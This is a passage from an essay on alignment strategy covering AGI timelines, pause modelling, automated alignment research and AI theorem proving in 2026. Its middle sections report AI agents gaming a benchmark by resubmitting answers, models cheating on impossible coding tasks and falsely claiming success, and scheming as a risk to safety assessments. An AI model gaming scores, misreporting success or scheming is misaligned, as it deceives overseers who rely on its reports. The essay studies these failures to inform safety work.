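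He replied that policymakers don't need to judge whether a solution is generations away. They can much more easily find out that the problem is unsolved, that experts disagree on how to solve it, and that most leaders in the field see a serious chance of not solving it in time. This seems right, and it makes the case for caution less dependent on MIRI's authority. But a government that knew only that alignment was unsolved and disputed might reasonably choose a pause of a few years with more research funding, rather than the indefinite moratorium Yudkowsky wants.

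Bensinger added that MIRI's leaders don't all think alignment is extraordinarily hard. He quoted Soares, who had called it "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field". Soares thought the problem was trickier because people would probably have to master general intelligence before spending much time with working examples, but this alone did not undermine his hope. He was pessimistic because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts, and he didn't expect most people to accept that they needed to until it was too late. He therefore doubted mostly whether people would find a solution in time, and less whether they could find one at all.

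Seth Herd, another writer on alignment, tried to explain why these disagreements persist. In *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, he listed the weaknesses of people and societies as the first reason. It took him a long time to see how much MIRI's position depends on the premise that people will handle the problem badly, and once he saw it he agreed. If so, a technical argument that alignment is easier than MIRI thinks would leave much of its pessimism intact, because careless developers could still fail.

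Another commenter thought MIRI had done harm by giving up, because it discouraged young people who might have solved the problem. If it did discourage them, MIRI's forecast would be partly self-fulfilling. Someone else had also found the decision demoralising but intended to keep working on the problem. They replied that people should do what they think works, and not pursue a plan they have no faith in so that others will try it.

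### Two theorists disagree about the deadline

Much of this assumes that AGI is near, but people who work on the same foundational questions disagree sharply about that. In the 2025 dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, challenged Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*. Demski gave about a 60% chance that AGI would arrive by 2030. By AGI he meant a system that could do almost anything better than people and improve itself rapidly. Benson-Tilsen gave under a 4% chance that the AI companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030. He said a forecast of 15% would not have seemed so strange to him.

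In the simple model of the race, a 60% chance within five years corresponds to a yearly rate of about 18%, and a 4% chance to a rate of 0.8%. If solutions arrive at 5% a year, P is 21% at the first rate and 86% at the second. Neither of them thinks the yearly chance will stay constant, but the comparison shows how strongly P depends on the deadline. Any plausible disagreement about the value of one more research team would change P much less.

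Demski began with a rough comparison in which GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. He suggested that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would not be a coincidence, because the models learn from human-written text. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

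Demski then argued that new training methods had already raised the ceiling twice. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people do often enough to leave many examples. Companies then trained models on human judgements of their answers, which raised the limit to what people can recognise, since people can recognise better answers than they can write. From 2024 they trained models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and kept the reasoning that led to correct results, so human judgement no longer limited the training. He thought an AI might eventually work out everything that follows from combining what people already know, which would go far beyond any human expert and might be dangerous in itself.

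Benson-Tilsen thinks general intelligence probably needs several deep algorithmic ideas, which a computer doesn't contain by default. Evolution found its ideas through an immense search, with rich feedback on how well each design worked. He sees no strong evidence that researchers have found most of the ideas they need, so he thinks forecasts of when general intelligence will arrive should be spread over many decades.

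The performance of language models doesn't change his mind much. People used to assume that anything able to hold a fluent conversation would be generally intelligent. When a machine managed it, they concluded that the machine was more intelligent than expected, but they should also have concluded that conversation takes less intelligence than they had thought. He also doubts that a model can pick up the missing ideas from its training data. Mathematicians publish a proof without the false starts and small hunches that led to it, so the text mostly omits the process of discovery.

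Demski agreed that the models of the time were weak on novel problems. A model could explain category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, like a good textbook, then make basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly unusual way. When he asked it to prove something new, its proof tended to contain a hidden step that assumed the conclusion. He suspected this came partly from training models to satisfy requests rather than admit they were stuck.

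Another participant, Mateusz Bagiński, compared Demski's confidence with the optimism that safety researchers often criticise. An optimist can answer each alignment problem as someone raises it, but the next problem may be one that nobody has thought of. Bagiński argued that Demski could likewise suggest a way round each weakness of language models, but should expect others that nobody had listed. Demski replied that failure has different consequences in the two cases. Alignment researchers may lose everything the first time they miss a problem, but capabilities researchers can try again. They also don't need to fix every weakness, since an AI good enough at programming to speed up AI research could help them find the rest.

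Benson-Tilsen accepted that automation could speed up the research that leads to AGI, but thought it unlikely to do so by much more than a factor of two. He argued that the important ideas are of a kind most people never have, and that a researcher with ten times as much spare time doesn't have ten times as many. He also didn't think the companies were looking for those ideas, so he questioned whether tripling the speed of their work would make a difference.

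This is Soares's argument about serial time applied to capabilities. If deep ideas come slowly no matter how many people look for them, and both AGI and alignment need such ideas, then AGI is further away and slow progress in alignment theory is less alarming. In its update, MIRI instead took GPT-4 as evidence that AGI might need few or no further advances.

Some of the evidence has become outdated since 2025. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so it is no longer plausible that they fail as soon as a problem differs from the textbook. Benson-Tilsen's main claim can still be defended in a narrower form, because proving a stated theorem is different from inventing the concept that makes the theorem worth stating.

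### If the boom ends without AGI

Demski expects growth in computing investment to slow around 2030 unless something extreme happens by then. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by that point, he thinks the chance of it arriving in any given year should fall steeply, because progress will slow and because its absence will be evidence against the current approach. His forecast is therefore split between a near date and a much later one, which matters a great deal for slow research. He admitted that his median also depends on whom he has talked to most recently, and that it has swung between a few years and several decades.

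Suppose the yearly chance of AGI is 18% for five years and 3% after that (the 3% is an invented figure). If the yearly chance of a solution is 5%, P rises from 21% to 34%. If a solution also takes at least 15 years, P rises from 1% to 19%. Almost all the value of slow theoretical research then comes from the 40% chance that the next five years pass without AGI. The yearly chance of AGI might fall more gradually than this, since companies often take longer than planned to use new chips and new ideas, and a gradual fall would make both increases in P smaller.

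Someone can think AGI will probably arrive by 2030 and still want people to work on theory that needs twenty years. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen argued that people should also prepare for worlds in which AGI is 20 or 50 years away. A reply to *Broad Timelines* argued that most people should still concentrate on short timelines, because those worlds are riskier, fewer people have had time to prepare for them, and it is easier to plan for a future that resembles the present. A whole field can reasonably act on both views by dividing its people between the cases. The reply is less persuasive for someone whose only skill is slow mathematical research and who has little to offer in the next three years.

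### METR's estimate of the pace

Better evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research appeared in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

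The figure comes from an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

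Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

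If the estimate is right, forecasts that assumed the old pace give dates that are too late. The median in MIRI's 2023 poll was the autumn of 2032, nearly six years from now. If that meant six years of progress at the old speed, the same progress would take three years at twice the speed, which brings the date to the end of 2029. It would take about four and a half years at 1.3 times the old speed, and two years at three times. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so the pace may rise further. But the calculation assumes that the rest of the industry is speeding up as much as Anthropic, and the lower figure of 1.4 gives some reason to doubt that.

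METR's finding supports Demski's account of how progress speeds up, since AI that is good at programming does seem to be helping companies build better AI. It doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen, who had said he wasn't predicting how fast companies could do what they were already doing. METR measured tasks with clear answers, and he thinks AGI depends on something else. People who share his view can accept the factor of two and still expect AGI to take a long time, but others should now expect less time than MIRI's researchers did in 2023. Alignment theory would then have to speed up too, just to have the same chance of succeeding in time.

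### What a pause would buy

In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd gives the usual way of choosing between delay and research: if alignment is very hard, people must shut AI development down or probably die, and if it is less hard, they should mainly work on alignment. A reply pointed out that how much risk someone sees does not determine whether they want governments to intervene. Someone might expect disaster and still think government involvement would make it more likely, while someone else might see only a moderate risk and still want governments to end the race between companies.

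The model of the race suggests that difficulty can even point the other way. Imagine a pause of D years during which transformative AI can't arrive and theoretical research carries on as before. With no minimum wait, a solution comes first either if someone finds it during the pause or if it wins the ordinary race afterwards:

P(S before A) = (1 − e^(−sD)) + e^(−sD) · s / (s + a)

The table uses the rate of arrival implied by MIRI's poll, a bit under 8% a year, and three different beliefs about theory.

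| Rate at which theory succeeds | No pause | 10-year pause | 30-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year from the start | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| Nothing for 15 years, then 5% a year | 12% | 27% | 71% |
| 0.4% a year from the start | 5% | 9% | 16% |

The pause helps least in the last row, where the problem is nearly hopeless for today's researchers and even thirty years adds only 11 percentage points. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to use the time to change who does the research. To someone who thinks the problem is tractable but slow, a pause helps much more. In the middle row, thirty years adds 59 points and turns a probable failure into a probable success. Jeremy Gillen, who works on agent foundations, ranks delay above research.

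Whether that ranking makes sense also depends on the chance of getting a pause, which MIRI thinks is small. In the first row, a guaranteed doubling of the rate at which theory succeeds raises P from 39% to 56%, and a 30-year pause would need to be at least 36% likely to be worth as much. In the middle row, doubling the rate after the minimum raises P only from 12% to 18%, and a 9% chance of the pause is enough. The belief that theory needs serial time is therefore a stronger reason for delay than pessimism about its difficulty. In practice nobody faces this choice, since one person's efforts won't double the rate of progress or add nine percentage points to the chance of a treaty.

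The formula also assumes that a year of research during a pause is as good as any other year. Some critics of pauses deny this. One argued that a year-long halt to making semiconductors in 2003 would have delayed everything by a year and added almost nothing to alignment, and that the same was probably true of 2013 and even 2018. Few people were working on the problem in those years, and they had no advanced models to study. Theorists need advanced models less than experimenters do, so the objection applies less strongly to them. Still, it suggests that a late pause is better than an early one, provided it isn't too late.

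A more serious problem arises when the pause ends. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* noted that progress may then partly catch up with its old trend, so that powerful AI arrives later but people have less time with the last systems before it. If the yearly chance of arrival jumps to 20% after a ten-year pause, P in the first row is 51%, still well above the 39% without a pause. In the middle row, P falls from 12% without a pause to 7%, because the pause ends five years before theory could succeed and development is faster afterwards. A short pause could therefore harm the research that most needs time, so supporters of a pause have to favor either a long one or rules that keep development slow once it ends.

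MIRI asks for the first of these, a halt that lasts until people understand the problem far better. If governments won't agree to it, MIRI's second choice is an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field if policymakers later decide they must. With an off switch, governments could delay a pause until there are better models to study. But somebody has to recognise the right moment, and if AI research has doubled its speed, then in the year a committee takes to decide, the field will make as much progress as it used to make in two.

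Support for slowing down no longer comes only from people who think alignment is hopeless. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI probably isn't close, but he wants everyone to stop and ban it immediately because he considers even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everybody intolerable. In September 2026, during METR's review, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). At the time, Anthropic was improving its own models at about twice its earlier rate. A developer that fears its competitors may want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone, which is why MIRI's plan depends on an agreement between governments.

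## 2023 to 2026: can AI do the conceptual work?

Even without a slowdown at AI companies, alignment theory might keep up if AI does most of it. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, is now at Anthropic and still argues for a version of this plan. The plan should appeal to anyone worried about serial time, because a fast enough AI could shorten even the work that people can't divide among themselves, but only if it can do the conceptual part.

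In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "alignment MVP", after Leike's term "minimum viable product", for the system the plan needs. It would safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith used to judge how hard alignment is by asking whether people could align a superintelligence by themselves, but he now thinks this was the wrong question. An alignment MVP can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and he thinks it is probably much easier.

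### Which research speeds up first?

The plan has a timing problem, because AI may not be able to do this research until it is already dangerous. Carlsmith expects any AI that could seize control to be capable of top-level alignment research too, so somebody should have suitable systems for at least a short time before a disaster. A commenter doubted this, arguing that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would probably be better at taking power than at alignment research. Carlsmith agreed that this might be true at some levels of ability, but said it wasn't his main concern.

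Capable systems might also be scheming, that is, covertly pursuing their own goals while appearing to cooperate. Some people think any AI able to do serious science at the top human level would scheme by default. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming. If the first AIs capable of the research come soon, he expects developers to train them in much the same way as those models. If these AIs did turn out to be schemers, he would look for another plan first, and at most use them for work that people can check very thoroughly.

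AI may also speed up capabilities research before it can help with theory. In the simple model of the race, P rises from 20% to 38% if AI doubles the arrival rate and makes theory five times faster at the same moment. Now suppose that it doubles the arrival rate today but can't help theory for another L years. With s = 5% and a = 40%,

P = (1 − e^(−(s+a)L)) · s / (s + a) + e^(−(s+a)L) · 5s / (5s + a)

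A one-year delay cuts P from 38% to 29%, and a two-year delay cuts it to 22%. A delay of two and a half years returns it to 20%, the same as if neither side had AI.

One forecaster tried to predict which kind of research AI will speed up first. He rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, such as the quality of feedback and the need for computing power, and averaged his ratings with those of three chatbots. The capabilities areas scored 6.45 out of 10 on average and the safety areas 5.21, with alignment theory last at 4.04. Theory scored even that high mostly because it needs hardly any computing power. Without that factor it would score 1.6, compared with 7.8 for making AI systems cheaper to train and run.

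These ratings are rough guesses, and a critic thought they were unfair to safety research on one point. Once AI can do tasks that take a week, developers will need weeks to tell whether a new model is better than the old one. Much safety research can use shorter tasks, so it may not slow down as much.

### How people could check the work

Setting scheming aside, Carlsmith is most concerned about whether people can tell good AI research from bad. They can examine the work itself or the process that produced it. For example, someone who wants to know if a string theory textbook is accurate can check its claims or look at the authors' reputations and the peer review. Researchers usually know that a human colleague is trying to do good work, but they have much less evidence of this about an AI.

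AI can help people check both a piece of work and the process that produced it. Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, for example by breaking it into smaller pieces or having two AIs debate it. To check the process, researchers can train an AI on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still mark. If it does well, that is some evidence that it would also do well on problems too hard for them to mark.

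How well any of this works depends on the type of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three:

- In "number-go-up" research, the main test is whether some measurement improved. A lot of capabilities research is like this.
- In normal science, people judge whether an experiment was sound and what it means. They disagree more, but experiments and mathematics eventually settle many of the disputes.
- In conceptual research, neither experiments nor mathematics help much at the time when people need to judge the work, so they can only think and argue about it. His examples include philosophy and futurism, where experts have a much weaker record of coming to agree.

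The categories depend on how people can check the work, not on how much thought it takes. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's relativity as conceptual research, though it was a great conceptual advance, because it made predictions and people could check its mathematics. He does count *Logical Induction*, because no experiment shows whether its definition captures good reasoning, even though anyone with the training can check its theorems.

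Most current alignment research consists of experiments on AI models, and Carlsmith thinks it resembles normal science. In some ways it is easier than biology, because researchers can look inside a model and repeat an experiment at computer speed. He therefore expects AI to take over this work first. People could then use a huge amount of automated experimental research to improve how they check conceptual work. For example, they might keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could reproduce the results with its help. They might also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them.

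Carlsmith concludes that "we have a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he expects such advances to matter on the way to a safe superintelligence. He also thinks extra time would be extremely valuable even with an MVP, because rushing the research while AI rapidly improves itself would be very dangerous.

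A reader replied that capabilities research can ultimately be checked against objective measures, such as developers' revenue or the world's production of chips and electricity, while the final check on alignment research is human judgement, which may be wrong. Capabilities researchers can also recover from failure and try again. The reader concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, in which case no amount of work on automated alignment would let alignment research be automated first, and societies would need laws or norms to hold capabilities back. Carlsmith said he basically agreed.

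Another commenter thought Carlsmith underestimated how much normal science depends on conceptual work. In the commenter's example, two published experiments gave very different times for the body to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating them would only confirm both numbers. Somebody had to realise that one experiment wasn't measuring what its authors thought. Carlsmith answered that once someone, or an AI, suggests this explanation, people can test it. The commenter replied that this works when the AI points out a gap, but people have nothing to test if it says nothing is missing.

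That last objection applies especially to alignment theory, where a definition can easily leave out part of the concept it is meant to capture. An AI that failed to detect the omission would produce correct theorems about the wrong concept.

### Slop

John Wentworth thinks this kind of failure is more likely to cause a catastrophe than scheming is. In his scenario, a company has an AI that can greatly speed up research, and its alignment team asks it how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces slop, which looks fine at first glance. The team can't test the proposal on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's life, so it misses the mistake and believes the problem is solved. The company then lets its AI improve itself, and nobody finds the mistake until it is too late.

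Abram Demski found the scenario plausible and in 2025 proposed what he called anti-slop interventions. He had noticed that better models produced more convincing mistakes. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose false proofs fooled him even briefly, and with the newer o1 he took longer to find the errors. He wanted AI that uses what it knows in every relevant context, recognises the limits of its knowledge, and corrects its errors instead of defending them. He admitted that such research would almost certainly speed up capabilities progress too. But if companies were going to race anyway, he preferred that they use AI that judges its own safety proposals realistically.

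A critic objected that AI that produces slop is just AI that isn't very good yet. The critic thought that the main thing AI still lacks for superintelligence is the ability to reason correctly about unfamiliar subjects, so fixing slop a day sooner would also bring the danger a day sooner. The critic also asked why an AI whose safety ideas are slop would have any better ideas for improving itself. Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether a change makes an AI perform better and discard it if it doesn't, but they can't do that with the change's long-term effects, which are what alignment is about.

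Another reader asked Demski what research he hoped to speed up. The reader thought the models were nowhere near inventing something like logical induction, and doubted that they could help with tiling agents, the problem of how an agent can trust its successor. Demski thought the models could be useful for tiling if they made up fewer fake proofs, but were worse than useless until then. He also thought that if theorists knew when one agent can justifiably trust another, they might work out when people can justifiably trust an AI, which would give alignment a formal target.

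The reader accepted that AI might become extremely good at proving theorems, but was much more pessimistic about its ability to find good ways to formalise ideas. Demski replied that alignment needs both, and that people often have to invent new concepts to prove a new theorem. He compared AI to a robot that does the heavy lifting in a job.

Since then AI has begun to prove major theorems, often with proofs that a computer can check. This makes fake proofs much less of an obstacle once somebody has stated a theorem in a form the computer can read. But a proof checker can't verify that the theorem defines trust correctly, so the reader's doubt about formalisation still matters.

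This is also why Wentworth expects human understanding to keep limiting how much work people can usefully hand over to AI. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 theories, of which 10 are right, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The reviewer ends up with 9 right theories and 99 wrong ones, so only 8% of those accepted are right. If the AI proposes 10,000 theories in the same proportion, the figure is still 8%, but if the reviewer learns enough to accept only 1% of the wrong ones, it rises to 48%.

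### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute make the most detailed argument about undetected mistakes (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They assume that the AI isn't scheming and ask what could still go wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which people and copies of one AI study how to align its successor. They finish with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor isn't scheming. If the probability is high enough, the successor works on the next assessment, and people gradually hand over more of the research. Bowkis and colleagues worry that the research could look convincing but be wrong. The plan could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the successor, but then everyone would know that it had failed.

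They call a task crisp if it has a clear standard of success, as proving a theorem does, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Nobody can define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise one when they see it. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgement is systematically wrong.

Alignment research contains at least two such tasks. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so they study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and have to judge how much they can infer from these about the powerful AI. They must then combine many uncertain results into one estimate. In most sciences, later work exposes bad judgements like these, but in alignment the mistake might only be discovered after a company has released a dangerous AI.

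Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI's may be harder to catch:

- Training an AI to win human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- AI makes mistakes that a person wouldn't, so reviewers don't look for them. An AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
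- Aligning a superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow.
- AI can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.
- Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The argument that this will change as tasks get harder to check is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how much more often reviewers would miss AI errors than human ones.

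The last reason on the list can make a safety assessment wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose assessors start with even odds that a new AI is scheming, and each of ten studies finds something twice as likely from an honest AI as from a schemer. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI works, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false and a schemer would pass every test as easily as an honest AI. Taking that possibility into account, the chance of scheming is about 9%, and another hundred studies that rely on the same assumption would leave it at about 9%.

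An AI could pick out a few key studies to make the dependencies easier to see, but people would then have to trust its choice. The plan also needs a good assessment for every generation. If each assessment independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance of all being right for ten generations would be about 60%.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two main remedies. Developers could train an AI on related tasks that people can judge, and rely on its learning to carry over to the tasks people can't judge. But nobody can directly measure whether it has carried over, so this approach needs a theory of how AI generalises, or a better way to judge the hard tasks. The other remedy is scalable oversight, which splits a hard task into smaller pieces. Some of those pieces would still need fuzzy judgements, and existing methods offer no good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one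 another.

Both remedies are open research problems, and the paper suggests ways to study them. Researchers could test whether non-experts with AI help can judge work that experts have already judged, or have one team hide errors in a set of papers for another team to find. They could also train an AI to replace a large body of research with a few new studies that people have time to check.

Theory is unusual because checking a proof is a crisp task, but judging whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a real AI is a fuzzy one. An error in that judgment would undermine every result that relies on those assumptions.

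### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic has tested how far AI can get when the standard of success is clear. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. This imitates people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

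The methods didn't always transfer. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a full-sized Anthropic model, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected they hadn't adapted the method well enough.

The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One was to change a single answer, resubmit the whole set and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer.

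A larger experiment followed in August, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that tests can already measure, including deception, flattery and seeking power. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and then spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small model. Each attempt got about half an hour on one chip. The agents saw their scores on three to five tests, but never saw the final test. The scores were combined so that failing to improve on any one test reduced the total to zero.

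On all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test, and the gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The gains were far from complete, though. In two runs on flattery, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. An earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* also reported that the retrained models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The check for lost ability missed this because it could only detect larger drops.

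Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150, so the same money buys many more attempts by agents.

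The agents did equally well whether or not they started from a human idea. They mostly refined what was already in the literature, and on flattery 98% of their methods were versions of one known technique. That approach is sensible when a good technique exists, but nobody has found one yet for the foundational problems.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples were enough to raise that model's score in an alignment audit to 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released. This is the nearest thing so far to one AI aligning its successor. However, Sonnet had been working to raise the score on that same audit, so the 65% probably overstates how much the model's behaviour changed in general.

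### The same model without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two machine-learning papers that weren't yet public. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional computing for experiments. The papers' authors then marked its work as they would a conference submission.

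They rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human authors. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Other AIs reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

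Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. GPT-5.6 Sol's work on one of the questions had nearly all the same problems, but both models are several months old and companies have since released stronger ones. Kirgis and colleagues and Anthropic used the same model, so its abilities can't explain why it did so well in one experiment and so badly in the other. More likely, the agents did well when they could use a score to decide which ideas to drop, and badly when they had to rely on research taste, the judgement of what is worth pursuing.

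Alignment theory has no such score, so the Anthropic experiments are weak evidence that AI can solve the foundational problems. They are better evidence for Leike's plan, which depends on AI taking over experimental work first, because they show that AI has begun to do so.

AI could also help theory indirectly. Wen and colleagues want to hand measurable problems to AI so that people have more time for the vague ones. They expect the main difficulty will then be designing tests that AI can work toward without cheating. In experimental work, designing tests is one task among many, but in theory it requires deciding what would count as success, which is the formalisation step that MIRI found slowest. Chen and colleagues warn that the next failures may show up only after an AI has worked for days, which would leave researchers time for far fewer attempts. They think alignment may then improve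 more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

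## 2026: AI proves major theorems, and what that does for alignment theory

Much of mathematics gives an AI a score to improve, because a computer can check a finished proof, but alignment theory has no such score. In 2026 AI went from solving research-level exercises to settling some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

The year began with First Proof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' own research whose proofs they had not published. OpenAI shared its attempts at all ten on 14 February and believes at least five are probably correct. It was at first confident of another proof but changed its mind after mathematicians reviewed it.

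In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős thought that among n points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. By August, OpenAI had solved ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade, and it put the cost of each solution at under $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. But even if nine attempts in ten had failed, each solution would have cost only about $20,000.

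In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. Better methods reduce the exponent, but under the hypothesis the exponent must still grow in proportion to n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n once n is large enough.

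A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Within a day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, although it found something new about the underlying function.

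On 2 December Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved way of moving the points of such a space) maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. An internal Claude model found an operator that doesn't. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof and ran it through three separate checkers, all of which accepted it.

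### The questions were already precise

People had stated every one of these problems precisely before an AI worked on it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls the unit distance problem simple to explain and mathematically deep. First Proof, which consisted of finished statements, warned that most research is not like this. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a February roundup that most modern research is about working out what the question is.

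The Riemann hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts had vetted the wording, so the Lean and Mathlib communities could certify 17 million lines without first understanding them. They used two programs to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several others to check the proof.

Even in mathematics, people can attach a correct proof to the wrong statement. The auditors of the invariant subspace result had to check, among other things, that the code was really about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had found counterexamples in the wider class of Banach spaces decades earlier, so a correct proof about those would not have been new. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a guide to reactions to the Riemann proof, describes another mismatch. Three researchers found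 that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, didn't correspond to the written proof, so the computer had checked a theorem but not the argument that people were reading. Mistakes of this kind seem much more likely when the subject is trust or deception, which have no standard definitions.

### Kumar's argument

A proof oracle is a system that settles well-specified mathematical questions on request but need not supply good questions or concepts. On 20 May, the day of the Erdős announcement, Yudhister Kumar argued that something close to one was coming and that it would help safety more than capabilities. His argument has five steps:

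1. AI will probably be nearly superhuman at mathematics by early 2027. More concretely, he expected an OpenAI model to settle almost any well-specified problem more efficiently than any person, except perhaps a single expert on it.
2. AI is getting better at mathematics much faster than at automating AI research. He cited forecasts with medians of June 2028 for an automated programmer and December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher.
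3. There will therefore be a period in which people's ability to verify and understand AI systems rigorously grows faster than the systems' capabilities.
4. What people gain from this period depends on how well they can write specifications, meaning precise statements of what to prove. It also depends on their tools and on organisations that can put a lot of money to use. Kumar knew of basically nobody building a system that could turn more than $100 million of computing into mathematics useful for safety.
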